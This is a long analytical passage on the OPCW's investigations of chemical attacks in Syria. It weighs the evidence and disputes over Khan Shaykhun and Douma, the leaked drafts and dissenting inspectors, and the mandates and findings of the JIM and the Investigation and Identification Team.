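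This matters more for some findings than for others. The finding that the 11 people had been exposed did not rely on samples collected by others. The identification of sarin at the crater did, but both sides of the war had supplied soil, and the results were broadly consistent. The White Helmets and the Syrian government had no obvious reason to cooperate in a forgery, and the government itself assumed in its explanation that sarin had been released at the crater. The results could not show how the sarin got there, since soil from a staged attack would have given the same ones.

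Linking the sarin to Syria's stockpile required some confidence that the soil samples were authentic, but not an unbroken chain of custody. Anyone faking the samples would have needed sarin with the right combination of impurities, which Edmond Mulet, the head of the JIM, told the UN Security Council would be very difficult to reproduce. This did not rule out that an armed group had acquired Syrian sarin or its precursor DF.

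The chain of custody mattered most for the bomb fragments. According to information the JIM received, a filler cap found in the crater matched Syrian chemical bombs. It would have been close to decisive evidence if inspectors had recovered it themselves, but unidentified people had removed it, and the JIM accepted that the missing chain of custody reduced its value. Photographs taken within three hours of the attack showed the cap and a larger piece of metal in the crater. One expert thought the buried objects lay too deep for someone to have planted them without leaving tool marks. This makes Syria's claim that they were planted unlikely, but fragments collected and sealed by inspectors would have been stronger evidence.

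Splitting the work between the two bodies made this problem worse. The FFM did not need bomb fragments to show that people had been exposed to sarin, so Üzümcü could reasonably decide that a visit was not worth the danger. The JIM needed the fragments to establish who was responsible. But it received the case almost three months after the attack, and the crater had been filled with concrete by the time it reported.

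The JIM also gave its critics an easy argument by taking no samples at the Shayrat air base. Its experts visited in October, when they checked flight records and photographed munitions. They reasoned that sampling was not worthwhile because a single chemical bomb would have left little trace on a base of about 10 square kilometres, and they did not know where to look. A negative result would have meant almost nothing, especially six months after the attack. But the experts were already there, and a few samples from where crews loaded aircraft would have taken little effort and might have revealed something.

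Better custody would not have removed all the distrust. Sellström was a chief UN weapons inspector in Iraq in the 1990s, investigated the Ghouta attack in 2013 and later advised the JIM. In *Lessons from Weapons Inspections in Iraq and Syria*, he recalls that Western intelligence agencies, influenced by their governments' wish to topple Saddam Hussein, kept feeding the inspectors stories of Iraqi violations. After the invasion of 2003, a US commission found that American intelligence had been "dead wrong" about Iraq's weapons. Governments outside the West therefore had good reason to be wary of inspectors who depended on Western expertise and information.

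Sellström also criticises some of his colleagues, saying that many investigators in the JIM's early work thought the culprit was obvious from the start and that some refused to consider other explanations. The eight scenarios in the Khan Shaykhun case were a safeguard against this, but the neglected hospital records suggest that the investigators did not apply it to everything.

He considers the Syrian government and its allies the main source of disinformation about the attacks, and the opposition a lesser one. He says this disinformation badly damaged trust in the 2017 inquiry and eventually led to the end of the JIM's mandate.

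## The dispute over the Douma findings

Critics of the Khan Shaykhun investigation could object that no inspector had visited the scene. A year later, in Douma, the FFM took its own samples, measured the holes in two roofs and examined the gas cylinders next to them. The argument over its findings was even more bitter, because two former OPCW inspectors rejected them.

### The attack and the two-week wait

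By April 2018 Douma was the last opposition-held town in Eastern Ghouta, which government forces had besieged for five years. The armed group Jaysh al-Islam controlled the town. On 6 April the group's talks with Russia broke down, and heavy air strikes resumed after a ten-day pause.

At about 7.30 the next evening, residents reported gas. Witnesses saw a yellow industrial cylinder on the roof terrace of an apartment block, with dead people on several floors below. A similar cylinder lay on a bed under a hole in the roof of a top-floor flat elsewhere in town, but nobody died there. Early reports put the death toll at between 40 and 70. Bellingcat's *Open Source Survey of Alleged Chemical Attacks in Douma* (2018) counted at least 34 bodies in online images, and witnesses later told the FFM that 43 people had died. The Syrian government denied the attack and accused Jaysh al-Islam's media wing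 of fabricating it. The group negotiated its surrender the next morning.

The Secretariat and Syria both proposed a mission on 10 April. The inspectors entered Syria on 14 April, the day of the American, British and French missile strikes. Syrian and Russian officials said that mines, explosives and fighters in hiding made Douma too dangerous, and the UN's security staff agreed. A UN party scouting the sites on 18 April met a hostile crowd, gunfire and a grenade, and two people reportedly died. The inspectors reached the apartment block on 21 April, two weeks after the attack, and the flat with the second cylinder on 25 April. Russian officers had toured the apartment block on 9 April.

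The delay permanently weakened the investigation. The dead had already been buried, so the team could not examine the bodies. The Secretariat considered exhuming them, but Syria replied with a list of conditions, and the Secretariat dropped the idea because so much time had passed. Nobody had guarded the apartment block, and many people had been able to reach the cylinder on its terrace. Syrian officials also said they had no authority to force open some locked flats in the building.

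### From the interim report to the final one

In its interim report of 6 July 2018, the OPCW (2018) said that laboratories had found no nerve agents in the environmental samples or in survivors' blood. They had found various chlorinated organic chemicals (carbon compounds containing chlorine) in samples from both sites. The team was still working out the significance of these chemicals and how the cylinders had reached the sites.

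The OPCW published its final *Report of the Fact-Finding Mission* on 1 March 2019. The team found "reasonable grounds that the use of a toxic chemical as a weapon took place". The chemical contained reactive chlorine and was "likely molecular chlorine", or chlorine gas. The team thought it "possible" that the cylinders were the source. It did not say who had used the gas, or that the cylinders had fallen from an aircraft.

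Chlorine disperses quickly, so the team looked for the compounds it leaves behind. Laboratories analysed 44 of the 129 samples. All the wood samples contained trichlorophenol, and two contained bornyl chloride. Neither occurs naturally in wood. Bornyl chloride forms when hydrogen chloride, a product of decomposing chlorine, reacts with a substance in coniferous wood. Other toxic gases, such as phosgene, could also produce it, but they would not produce trichlorophenol. Household bleach could produce trichlorophenol, but the inspectors saw no signs of bleach at either site, and metal objects throughout the flat with the second cylinder had corroded. At the apartment block, the inspectors couldn't tell whether the corrosion had a chemical or a natural cause.

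The 39 witnesses' accounts are hard to reconcile. Some hospital staff said that patients had arrived covered in dust and short of breath from smoke, and that a stranger then caused a panic by shouting "Chemical!" Other medical staff, residents and rescuers described a smell like chlorine but stronger, a yellow-green cloud, burning eyes and bodies with foam at the mouth. Videos from inside the apartment block showed about 20 dead people with no visible wounds.

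Experts in engineering, ballistics and metallurgy modelled the damage in three separate studies. They concluded that the cylinder on the terrace could have made the hole next to it. On their account, it hit the structure above first, which slowed it enough that it broke the concrete without falling through. The other cylinder went through the roof, hit the floor and carried on to the bed. The studies showed that falling cylinders could explain the damage, but they did not rule out other explanations.

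### The dissenters and the leaked drafts

In May 2019 the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, made up of critics of the official account, published a leaked engineering assessment dated two days before the final report. Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector who had helped the FFM in Douma, wrote the assessment. He thought both cylinders had more likely been placed by hand than fallen from an aircraft.

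The second dissenter, whom the OPCW calls Inspector B, had helped draft the interim report and later wrote to the Director-General to challenge the final one. WikiLeaks published internal documents about the dispute. According to Consortium News' *New Leaks Shatter OPCW’s Attacks on Douma Whistleblowers* (2020), a partisan account, the documents show inspectors complaining that senior officials had excluded them, distorted key evidence and ignored their findings.

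Drafts of the interim report also leaked. In the first, which was online by January 2020, the OPCW team wrote that materials at both sites had been in contact with one or more substances containing reactive chlorine. Its examples included chlorine gas, phosgene and the main ingredient of bleach, and it added that "the actual chemical was not identified". Another draft, the OPCW's *Report on the Progress of the Fact-Finding Mission* (2018), named the cylinders as the likely source of the chlorine. The published version contained neither statement.

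Inspector B raised concerns about the draft and then agreed in writing to the version the OPCW released, so his objections may have helped keep a premature claim out of it. In the final report, the team called the cylinders only a "possible" source, weaker wording than in the June draft. This does not fit the idea that officials simply pushed the findings in one direction. But the drafts show that staff disagreed about what the evidence supported, which readers of the published reports could not have known.

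### The second investigation

The Investigation and Identification Team (IIT), whose job was to identify perpetrators, reopened the case in January 2021. It never got into Douma. Syria had reported that both cylinders were destroyed, so the IIT worked with samples and remnants the FFM had collected in 2018. It hired ten outside experts, commissioned new chemical analyses, and reviewed statements from 66 witnesses and data on 70 samples.

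In its report of 27 January 2023, the OPCW (2023) found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders between 7.10 and 7.40 p.m., after leaving Dumayr air base under the control of the Tiger Forces, an elite army unit. The cylinder on the terrace ruptured and quickly released chlorine, killing 43 people whom the team identified by name. The other ruptured only partially and leaked slowly.

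Aircraft spotters had provided some of the earliest support for this account. Bellingcat reported within days of the attack that they had seen two Mi-8 helicopters leave Dumayr towards Douma half an hour before it, and that observers had seen two helicopters over the town shortly before it. Syria and Russia argued that a chemical attack would have been militarily and politically futile. But people who knew about the surrender talks told the IIT that the pressure on civilians after the attack and threats of heavier shelling had both played a key role in Jaysh al-Islam's decision to surrender.

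The team also considered whether someone had staged the attack, for example by bringing in bodies, placing the cylinders by hand or contaminating the rooms with bleach. It asked Syria and Russia for evidence. Syria did not reply. Russia sent no evidence and replied that the member states had exceeded their powers when they voted for such investigations in 2018.

### Was it chlorine or bleach?

The dissenters had a fair point about the chemistry in 2018, because several substances could have left the compounds the laboratories had found by then. The FFM's final report narrowed the possibilities by explaining which substances produce trichlorophenol, but its case against bleach relied heavily on what inspectors could see two weeks after the attack.

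The IIT gave a better answer to the bleach theory, one based on evidence. According to passages quoted by the news site EA WorldView, it argued that a forger would have needed a detailed plan to reproduce the pattern of concentrations in the samples, and could not have known where the inspectors would collect them. Even Russia had said in April 2019 that it did not dispute the possible presence of molecular chlorine on the cylinders.

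Russia also objected that the two laboratories had agreed on a chlorinated compound in only one of 33 environmental samples. In its written replies of May 2019, the OPCW (2019) said only that it treated each laboratory's findings as factual and that information about the laboratories was confidential. The laboratories may have tested for different compounds, which the Secretariat could have explained briefly. The results in the interim report suggest this, since one laboratory often listed chlorinated acids where the other listed chemicals typical of treated or exposed wood.

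Chemical evidence alone could not show how the gas was released. Syria claimed that someone had put the second cylinder on the bed and opened the valve, which would also have left traces of chlorine.

### Could chlorine have killed the victims so quickly?

The toxicological objection was more serious. People usually try to escape from chlorine because it burns the eyes and throat, but the FFM noted that the victims in the videos did not seem to have tried to escape or protect their airways, and it thought they had collapsed very quickly. The foam at their mouths was also heavier than the team would have expected from the airways alone. The FFM said it could not link the symptoms to a specific chemical without autopsies.

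Robinson (2021), the convenor of the group that published Henderson's assessment, alleges that officials removed a toxicological finding that ruled out chlorine as the cause of death. He says they also cut information about how the gas would have spread and about bodies in the basement. The final report did mention witnesses who saw bodies in the basement, and it openly left the cause of death unresolved. But in the main text the FFM merged the views of the five toxicologists it had consulted without saying whether any had ruled out chlorine. If one had, the FFM should have given readers the reasons.

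Russia asked how a cylinder holding 60 to 70 kilograms of chlorine, leaking through a 3-centimetre opening into a well-ventilated top floor, could have killed people on the first and second floors. The Secretariat's reply in May 2019 left the question open. It acknowledged that the FFM had not tried to relate the deaths to the amount of gas, because it did not know enough about the building and the air flow.

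There was enough chlorine to fill the building at a lethal concentration, but how fast it reached the lower floors needed explaining. Sixty kilograms of chlorine makes about 20 cubic metres of pure gas. Diluted to about 1,000 parts per million, a concentration that can kill within minutes, that gas would fill 20,000 cubic metres, far more than a small apartment block.

The IIT obtained two independently developed gas dispersion models and consulted a toxicologist who had never worked on the case. According to the report, as quoted by EA WorldView, all the models indicated that the gas would have spread to every floor within three minutes. Fernando Arias, the Director-General, told the Security Council that some people had moved upstairs because they knew chlorine was heavier than air. In UN News' *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian Government was behind deadly chlorine gas attack*, he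 explains that this took them closer to the cylinder, where the concentration was also lethal. This is a substantive answer to Russia's question and makes the rapid collapse much less puzzling, but it does not explain why the FFM handled the earlier toxicological advice as it did.

### Did the cylinders make the holes?

**An explosion could have made the hole in the terrace.** Russia suggested a 120-millimetre mortar or artillery shell, citing soot, bent reinforcing bars and fragment marks. The FFM had dismissed an explosion as the cause because it saw no typical fragment damage. But the Courage Foundation's *Analytical Points* (2019) noted that Henderson had recorded fragment marks and that a neighbouring roof had an almost identical hole, apparently from a mortar.

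The Secretariat answered mainly by quoting the FFM's report. It explained the soot by citing a witness who said someone had lit a fire in the room afterwards to remove the chemical. It also said, reasonably, that traces of explosive were to be expected in a town under bombardment. But it did not address the similar holes nearby, which were the critics' best evidence.

Henderson wrote that he could find no circumstances in which the second cylinder could have passed through the hole in the roof with its valve intact and its fins bent as they were. The FFM measured the hole at 166 by 105 centimetres and the cylinder at 140 by 35, so it could have gone through lying flat, although the frame around the cylinder took up some of the room. Forensic Architecture, a research group that reconstructs events from images, used the FFM's measurements and found an apparent error in Henderson's diagram.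 Russia objected that the hole was too large for the cylinder, which is hard to reconcile with Henderson's objection.

Russia argued that the cylinders were not damaged enough. It said a cylinder heavy enough to break a concrete roof should have been much flatter afterwards, with its valve and fins crushed or missing. The Secretariat referred Russia to the FFM's pictures of simulated and real damage. Readers could compare these pictures but couldn't use them to redo the calculations.

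Russia argued that the impact speeds in the FFM's models were too low for a cylinder dropped from a helicopter. The models used speeds of 30 to 60 metres per second, which Russia said matched a fall from 45 to 180 metres. Syrian helicopters flew above 2,000 metres to avoid gunfire, and Russia calculated that a cylinder dropped from that height would hit at about 200 metres per second and do far more damage. The Secretariat replied that the FFM had made no assumptions about aircraft because that was outside its mandate, but it did not address the physics.

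Russia's calculation also ignored air resistance, a flaw the Secretariat did not mention. Without air resistance, an object dropped from 2,000 metres would reach about 200 metres per second (the square root of 2 × 9.8 × 2,000 is 198). A blunt cylinder with a metal frame, falling partly sideways, would hit considerably more slowly.

The IIT did the work these objections called for. It consulted specialists in terminal velocity, missile trajectories and munitions, had two outside institutions carry out drop trials, and simulated almost 80,000 trajectories. It concluded that both cylinders had come from the air. These tests are a much stronger reply than the Secretariat's in 2019, though nobody could re-examine the cylinders, the most important objects, because they had been lost.

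The engineering evidence also has to be weighed with the other evidence. To stage the scene, someone would have had to bring dozens of bodies without visible wounds into the block during heavy shelling, find or make suitable holes in two roofs, plant the cylinders and spread the right chemicals. A helicopter attack is by far the more likely explanation, even if some details of the impacts remain open to argument.

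### The conflicting witnesses

The *Briefing note on the Final Report of the OPCW Fact-Finding Mission* criticises the FFM for merging all the testimony into one account without analysing the contradictions. The FFM's critics also asked why the team had held new interviews in October 2018, six months after the first ones, and how it had found the witnesses. The Secretariat answered that it had left no statements out of its summary and had to protect people's identities.

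Protecting witnesses justified withholding their names, but not failing to say which accounts the team found more credible. The FFM did not hide the conflicting hospital accounts, which are in its report, but it never explained how it had weighed them against the others.

The IIT later received reliable indications that medical staff, nurses and first responders had faced threats and coercion. It did not use these indications to decide who was responsible, but they are a reason to be cautious about testimony from people living under the control of a government that denied the attack.

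Since Assad's fall in December 2024, hospital staff who said in 2018 that there had been no chemical attack have been able to repeat or withdraw their statements without fear of his security services, though they may feel pressure from the new authorities to say the opposite. New interviews in Douma would help most if investigators spoke to people on both sides of the original disagreement and published how their accounts had changed.

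### The inquiry into the leaks

Arias opened an inquiry into the leak in July 2019. Melono (2020) told member states in *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General* that she had led the inquiry with the help of two outside investigators. They interviewed 29 people, but neither Henderson nor Inspector B cooperated.

The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) found that Henderson, whom it calls Inspector A, was not a member of the FFM. He served at the OPCW's command post in Damascus and played what the report called a minor supporting role. He visited some sites, took measurements at one and helped process the cylinders. In the summer of 2018, the team leader told him to stop contacting outsiders about an engineering study. He then engaged university professors, wrongly told them that the OPCW had officially hired them, and gave them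 a USB drive with highly protected files.

Inspector B did belong to the FFM, but he stayed at the command post because he lacked the training for field work. He left the OPCW in August 2018 and kept discussing confidential information with its staff. The FFM did most of its analysis in the last seven months of its investigation, and he was gone for about six of them. The investigators found that both men had seriously breached confidentiality, but they did not find enough evidence that either had put the assessment online.

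The men's limited access is relevant to their arguments. Henderson had not seen the outside experts' assessments of the cylinders or all the laboratory results and interviews, so he could not know everything that had led the FFM to a different conclusion. But he had handled the cylinders, and both men had previously been OPCW team leaders. Their job titles and their misuse of confidential files have no bearing on physical questions such as whether a cylinder fits through a hole.

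The inquiry's larger weakness was that the investigators did not assess the technical objections or examine the complaint that officials had altered the draft report and suppressed findings. The inquiry was also less independent than its use of outside investigators might suggest, because Melono was Arias's deputy. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Disputes OPCW Findings*, Bellingcat and other independent experts reviewed the leaked documents and concluded that they did not undermine the final report. Their review was a more useful answer to the objections than the inquiry was, because it dealt with the findings.

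Arias gave a separate reason for leaving Henderson's assessment out of the FFM's report. SABC News reported him as saying that it "pointed at possible attribution", which was beyond the mission's remit. This is only partly convincing. Whether the cylinders came from a helicopter was relevant to who was responsible, since the government had the helicopters. But the FFM itself had asked experts how the cylinders had hit the roofs, and their answer was also relevant to responsibility. If Henderson's calculations were wrong, the FFM could have said why without naming a culprit.

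### How governments used the dispute

Russia's military announced on 9 April 2018 that its representatives had found no evidence of a chemical attack in Douma. On 26 April, while the FFM was still working in Syria, Russia presented witnesses from the town at the OPCW's headquarters to support its claim that rescuers had staged the hospital videos.

In January 2020 Russia took the dispute to an informal meeting of Security Council members. Henderson told them that by the time of the interim report the team had "serious misgivings that a chemical attack had occurred", according to a summary that the United Nations (2020) circulated. He said that he was not a whistleblower and still held the OPCW in the highest regard. He wanted scientists and engineers to resolve the matter. The next speaker, Maxim Grigoriev of the Foundation for the Study of Democracy, presented statements from 15 witnesses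 in support of Russia's position.

In an April 2020 note in the OPCW's records, Syria sent the Secretariat a list of questions about the confidentiality inquiry and asked it to publish the answers. These requests were legitimate but inconsistent with Syria's own conduct. Syria said in 2018 that it was keeping the cylinders safe for its own investigation, never shared the results with the IIT, and then reported that the cylinders had been destroyed.

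Western governments had also committed themselves early. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syria a week before any inspector entered the apartment block, so a finding of no chemical attack would have deeply embarrassed them. Al-Bab (2019) recounts claims by Assad's defenders that the OPCW had manipulated evidence to justify the strikes. The governments' haste made it easier to portray the inspectors as working for them, though their interest in the finding does not make it false.

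The dispute continued after the IIT's report. Arias presented the report to the Security Council, where a senior UN official called for the perpetrators to be held to account, according to the United Nations. Syria rejected the report within a week, according to ICTJ's *Syria Slams Chemical Watchdog Report on 2018 Attack* (2023). Robinson maintains in *The Continuing Deception Over the Douma Alleged Chemical Weapons Attack* that the IIT still failed to deal with the anomalies.

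### What the OPCW did not publish

Some of this distrust was probably unavoidable, because Russia and Syria had rejected the allegation before the FFM collected any evidence. But the OPCW made its findings easier to dispute. Russia complained in April 2019 that the FFM had published no specific calculations for the cylinders and had not named its engineering experts. Witnesses in Syria needed anonymity, but the FFM could have published its calculations about steel and concrete for outside engineers to check.

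The OPCW could also have published Henderson's assessment in March 2019, along with the outside experts' reasons for disagreeing. Russia would certainly have quoted it, but Russia did so anyway after the leak, and by then the assessment looked like something the OPCW had tried to hide. The IIT later described the rival explanations and published its correspondence with Syria, but its report came almost four years after the FFM's.

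Careless summaries also added to the dispute. In a statement on the IIT's report, the OPCW (2023) quoted Arias as saying that the FFM had determined in 2019 that "highly concentrated chlorine gas" was used in Douma. The FFM had said only that the chemical was likely chlorine gas. It had reached no conclusion about the concentration, which the IIT established later.

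## Two bodies that named those responsible for attacks

The Fact-Finding Mission (FFM) could establish that someone had used a chemical weapon in Syria, but it had no mandate to name the attacker. Governments created two bodies for that. The UN Security Council set up the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM) in 2015, and Russia ended it with its veto two years later. In 2018 the OPCW's members voted for a successor that no single state could veto, the Investigation and Identification Team (IIT). The JIM's legal basis was hard to dispute, whereas the IIT's opponents have contested its legality from the start.

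### The JIM's mandate and findings

The UN Security Council gave the JIM its mandate in *Resolution 2235*, adopted unanimously on 7 August 2015. The JIM was to identify, "to the greatest extent feasible", the people, groups or governments behind chemical attacks in Syria, including organisers and sponsors. It could take up only cases in which the FFM had found that a chemical was used, or was probably used, as a weapon, but it could collect new evidence about them. Syria had to give it access to every relevant place, person and item that the JIM had reasonable grounds to ask for.

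The JIM's mandate ran for one year, and Russia could veto any extension. This weakened the JIM well before Russia's veto ended it. In autumn 2016 the Council at first extended the mandate only to 18 November, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2314*, and then added a year. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism* reports that Uruguay's delegate later said the JIM had been unable to operate for six months in 2016, and that Britain's delegate said its staff had left.

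The JIM identified who was responsible for six attacks, which are listed in the IIT's first report (OPCW, 2020). It held Syrian government forces responsible for attacks on Talmenes in April 2014 and on Sarmin and Qmenas on 16 March 2015, and the Syrian government responsible for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. It held the jihadist group Islamic State responsible for attacks on Marea in August 2015 and Umm Hawsh in September 2016.

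France's ambassador told the Security Council that the JIM had never been a Western tool, citing its findings against both Syria and Islamic State. That is a fair point, but only the findings against Syria carried political risk, because Islamic State had no allies on the Council. Uruguay's delegate noted that in February 2017 the Council had been unable to punish those responsible.

### Three vetoes in under four weeks

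On 24 October 2017 the United States asked the Council to extend the JIM for another year. Eleven members voted for the draft, Russia and Bolivia voted against it, and China and Kazakhstan abstained. The JIM's report on Khan Shaykhun was due two days later. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, wanted to read it before voting and had proposed adjourning until 7 November, but the Council rejected the proposal by eight votes to four. Britain's ambassador, Matthew Rycroft, objected that linking the mandate to the report would itself politicise the work.

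Rycroft was right in principle, because investigators cannot work freely if their jobs depend on whether a powerful government likes their next report. But the mandate had more than three weeks left, so a vote in early November would have done the JIM little harm. The sponsors also knew that Russia would probably veto the draft.

The JIM then blamed Syria for the Khan Shaykhun attack. On 16 November Russia vetoed a second American draft, which again received 11 votes in favour. Bolivia put a rival Russian text to the vote, but it received only four votes, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt 2 Resolutions on Investigative Mechanism in Syria* (2017). Like the American draft, the Russian text would have extended the JIM for a year, but it would also have asked the JIM to send investigators to Khan Shaykhun and the Shayrat air base. Some countries that were not Russia's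 allies also wanted better methods. Egypt abstained on the American draft and called for site visits, and Ethiopia voted for the draft despite doubts about the JIM's conclusions.

The next day Japan proposed a 30-day extension, which Russia also vetoed, according to UN News' *Security Council fails at fresh attempt to renew panel* (2017), and the mandate expired. This veto is the hardest to reconcile with Russia's stated wish to improve the JIM, since a month would have given members time to negotiate the changes Russia wanted. Sweden's delegate had said in October that 60 alleged attacks still needed investigating.

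### The vote of June 2018

Eleven governments, led by Western states and Japan, requested a special session of the OPCW's Conference of the States Parties, which met on 26 and 27 June 2018. Britain submitted the main draft and presented it as a way to fill the gap the JIM had left.

The OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) lists how each country voted in every vote. Kazakhstan, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and Burundi each proposed an amendment, and no amendment received more than 23 votes. Russia and China withdrew their draft in favour of Burundi's, which Burundi withdrew after the British text passed.

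The British draft passed by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions by SIPRI's count. It needed two-thirds of the votes cast, and the Conference does not count abstentions, so 71 of 106 was enough. If abstentions had counted, it would have needed 88 of 132 and failed by six. The 24 opponents included India, South Africa, Botswana and the Philippines as well as Russia, China, Iran and Syria. India and Botswana had also voted against some of the amendments, so they were not simply following Russia.

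In the 2018 decision *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use*, OPCW members instructed the Secretariat to "put in place arrangements to identify the perpetrators" of chemical attacks in Syria. The instruction covered attacks that the FFM had confirmed or found likely but that the JIM had not reported on. The Secretariat had to send its findings to the OPCW's Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General. The decision set no end date for this work, so Russia could not stop it by blocking a renewal.

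Members also gave the Secretariat a role outside Syria. A state investigating a possible chemical attack on its territory can ask the Director-General for experts to help identify those responsible. This would help a government whose enemies had used gas, but not people whose own government had used it, because that government would have to make the request.

### Whether the vote exceeded the treaty

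Russia, Syria and others argued that only the Security Council could assign blame for such attacks, and that the Conference could not give the Secretariat a task the treaty did not mention. Two days after the vote, Russia added in *Russia's Position on Entrusting the OPCW with Attributive Functions* (2018), a statement from its embassy in Nepal, that the OPCW had no right to evaluate the work of the JIM, which the OPCW had neither set up nor controlled.

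Supporters of the 2018 decision relied on the Conference's power under Article VIII to decide any question within the treaty's scope, its duty to review compliance, and the Secretariat's duty to carry out the tasks the Conference gives it. The decision also built on the treaty's rule that inspectors investigating alleged use must report clues to a weapon's origin. It required the Secretariat to identify perpetrators "by identifying and reporting on all information potentially relevant to the origin" of the weapons.

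The supporters have the better case on the wording. The treaty lets members act against a state that has broken it, and they can hardly do so for a chemical attack without deciding who carried it out. Other bodies can establish facts even though the Security Council has the main responsibility for international peace. Russia had also accepted in 2015 that the OPCW could help identify attackers, though under the Security Council's authority.

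The opponents have a stronger argument about procedure. The treaty already had detailed rules for investigating alleged attacks, but the Conference created a new kind of investigation in one paragraph and left the IIT to work out its own standard of proof and rules of evidence. The team tried to reduce this problem by stating in every report that it only establishes facts and cannot convict anyone or make a final finding that a state broke the treaty. That leaves the legal decision to the member states, but they relied heavily on the team's first report when they acted against Syria in 2020.

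The opponents also tried to block the IIT's funding. In November 2018 they forced a vote on the OPCW's 2019 budget, which included money for the team, and lost by 99 votes to 27. A year later they lost again, by 106 to 19. Members at the 2018 meeting also rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal for a group to examine the new arrangements. The IIT does not need a new mandate every year, but it does need a majority to approve its funding.

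### Choosing which attacks to investigate

The IIT started work in June 2019 as a small group of staff and outside experts from every region of the world, its coordinator said (OPCW, 2020). It counted 39 attacks that the FFM had confirmed or found likely, or 33 after removing the JIM's six cases. The total that the OPCW published in 2024 was only 20, presumably because the FFM had grouped attacks that the IIT counted separately.

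The team could not investigate them all, so it ranked them by the number of victims, the amount and apparent reliability of the evidence, and the chemical involved. It drew up a provisional list of nine and began with three attacks on Ltamenah, a town north of Hama, that happened within a week in March 2017. This was a sensible use of a small staff, but the selected attacks are not a representative sample, so the IIT's reports cannot be used to infer what share of all chemical attacks each side carried out.

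### Rival explanations and the standard of proof

The team tested four explanations in the Ltamenah investigation:

- someone prepared a chemical weapon elsewhere, brought it to the site and used it there
- an aircraft dropped it
- someone launched or spread it in another way
- only conventional weapons hit the site, and someone added chemicals later to blame the other side

In each case, the investigators asked whether the attackers had acted on orders or on their own. Faking an attack with real chemicals would itself count as using a chemical weapon, so the team could have named an armed group as the perpetrator if the evidence had supported that. The team checked the explanations against six kinds of evidence: the fighting and the weather, the weapon's impact, aircraft movements, the victims' symptoms, the remains of munitions and the chemical analysis.

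The team names a perpetrator only if it has enough reliable evidence for an "ordinarily prudent person" to reasonably believe that the person or organisation was involved. This is the "reasonable grounds" standard, which UN inquiries also use. Judges at the International Criminal Court apply a similar test when they issue an arrest warrant. They need proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict, so an IIT finding is closer to a well-supported accusation than to a verdict.

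Syria refused to recognise the IIT and gave it no access to the country. The team said it drew no conclusions from this about responsibility. It used the FFM's evidence, the JIM's archives, information from 16 states and its own interviews with 20 people. The JIM's experts had visited the Shayrat air base and read its flight records, so the Security Council's authority had brought some cooperation that the Conference's vote did not.

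### The five reports

The IIT had issued five reports by the spring of 2026, none in 2025. Global Issues' *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian military helicopter deployed chemical weapon* (2021) and Al-Monitor's *Probe finds Syrian air force likely used chlorine in 2018 attack* (2021) describe the second report. The fifth is the OPCW (2026) report on Kafr Zeita, a town near Ltamenah.

| Report | Attack | Agent | Party named |
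|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, 24 and 30 March 2017 | Sarin | Syrian air force, 50th Brigade of the 22nd Air Division |
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, 25 March 2017 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |
| April 2021 | Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force, helicopter under the control of the Tiger Forces |
| January 2023 | Douma, 7 April 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force, helicopter under the control of the Tiger Forces |
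| February 2024 | Marea, 1 September 2015 | Sulfur mustard | Islamic State |
| January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 | Chlorine | Syrian air force, helicopter under the control of the Tiger Forces |

The team has named those responsible for seven attacks in about six and a half years, while the JIM dealt with six in just over two. Three of the nine attacks on the provisional list, all from April 2014, still had no report.

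Kafr Zeita was the first case in which the team could work inside Syria. After Assad's fall, the new authorities gave it full access and original documents. The finding did not depend only on these authorities, who had an obvious interest in blaming the old government. The OPCW had kept the remains of the gas cylinder in its own storage since April 2017, and the team assessed 53 witness statements. It concluded that a helicopter from Hama air base had dropped the cylinder about 300 metres from a hospital built into a cave system, injuring 35 people whom it identified by name and affecting dozens more. In March 2026 the OPCW (2026) added a note to the report's table of cylinder markings, saying that industrial gas cylinders have many uses. A manufacturer's mark is not evidence that the manufacturer knew how someone would use the cylinder.

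### Ltamenah: the aircraft

The first report shows most clearly how the team got from physical evidence to a named unit. In March 2017 armed groups advanced to within 5 kilometres of the city of Hama and could fire rockets at its air base. Government forces counterattacked. The Syrian military had a reason to attack the town of Ltamenah because it was one of the armed groups' supply centres, though the IIT noted that the government's opponents might also have had a reason to stage an attack and blame the government.

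At about six in the morning on both 24 and 30 March, people south of the town heard an aircraft and then an impact that sounded different from an ordinary bomb. They smelled nothing, but some soon had pinpoint pupils and struggled to breathe, symptoms that fit sarin. The first attack affected at least 16 people and the second at least 60.

Networks of aircraft spotters in opposition areas watched air bases, listened to pilots' radio traffic and warned people to take shelter. Their records and other flight data showed a Su-22, a Soviet-designed ground-attack jet, leaving Shayrat air base before each attack. On 30 March the jet took off at 5.36, was flying north at about 5.50 and was back at 6.03. Shayrat is about 95 kilometres from Ltamenah, so the flight back would take a little over six minutes at 900 kilometres an hour. The bomb must therefore have fallen a few minutes before six, close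 to the witnesses' estimate.

Only the Syrian air force flew the Su-22 in that part of the country. Both squadrons that used it at Shayrat belonged to the 50th Brigade of the 22nd Air Division, so the team could name the brigade without knowing which squadron or pilot had carried out the attacks.

### Ltamenah: the bomb and the sarin

The team used metal fragments from the craters to identify what the aircraft had dropped, which flight records could not show. A specialised institute compared one heavy, cone-shaped piece from the 24 March attack with technical drawings and concluded that it was probably the nose of an M4000, a Syrian chemical bomb. The OPCW received this piece only in February 2018, almost 11 months after the attack. The team reconstructed the piece's history from interviews and from videos whose locations experts had confirmed. The team left out a second large fragment because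 its origin was uncertain and they could not fully confirm who had held it.

The fragments from 30 March were better evidence because of how the bomb works. An M4000 has two compartments, which crews fill separately through plugs. The front holds DF, the main ingredient of sarin, and the rear holds isopropanol and hexamine. A paddle then breaks the wall between them and mixes the contents. People at the site had recovered both filling plugs and part of the mixing paddle. The plugs were still closed, and the specialists struggled to open them. Laboratories found chemicals inside that are characteristic of sarin made by Syria's method.

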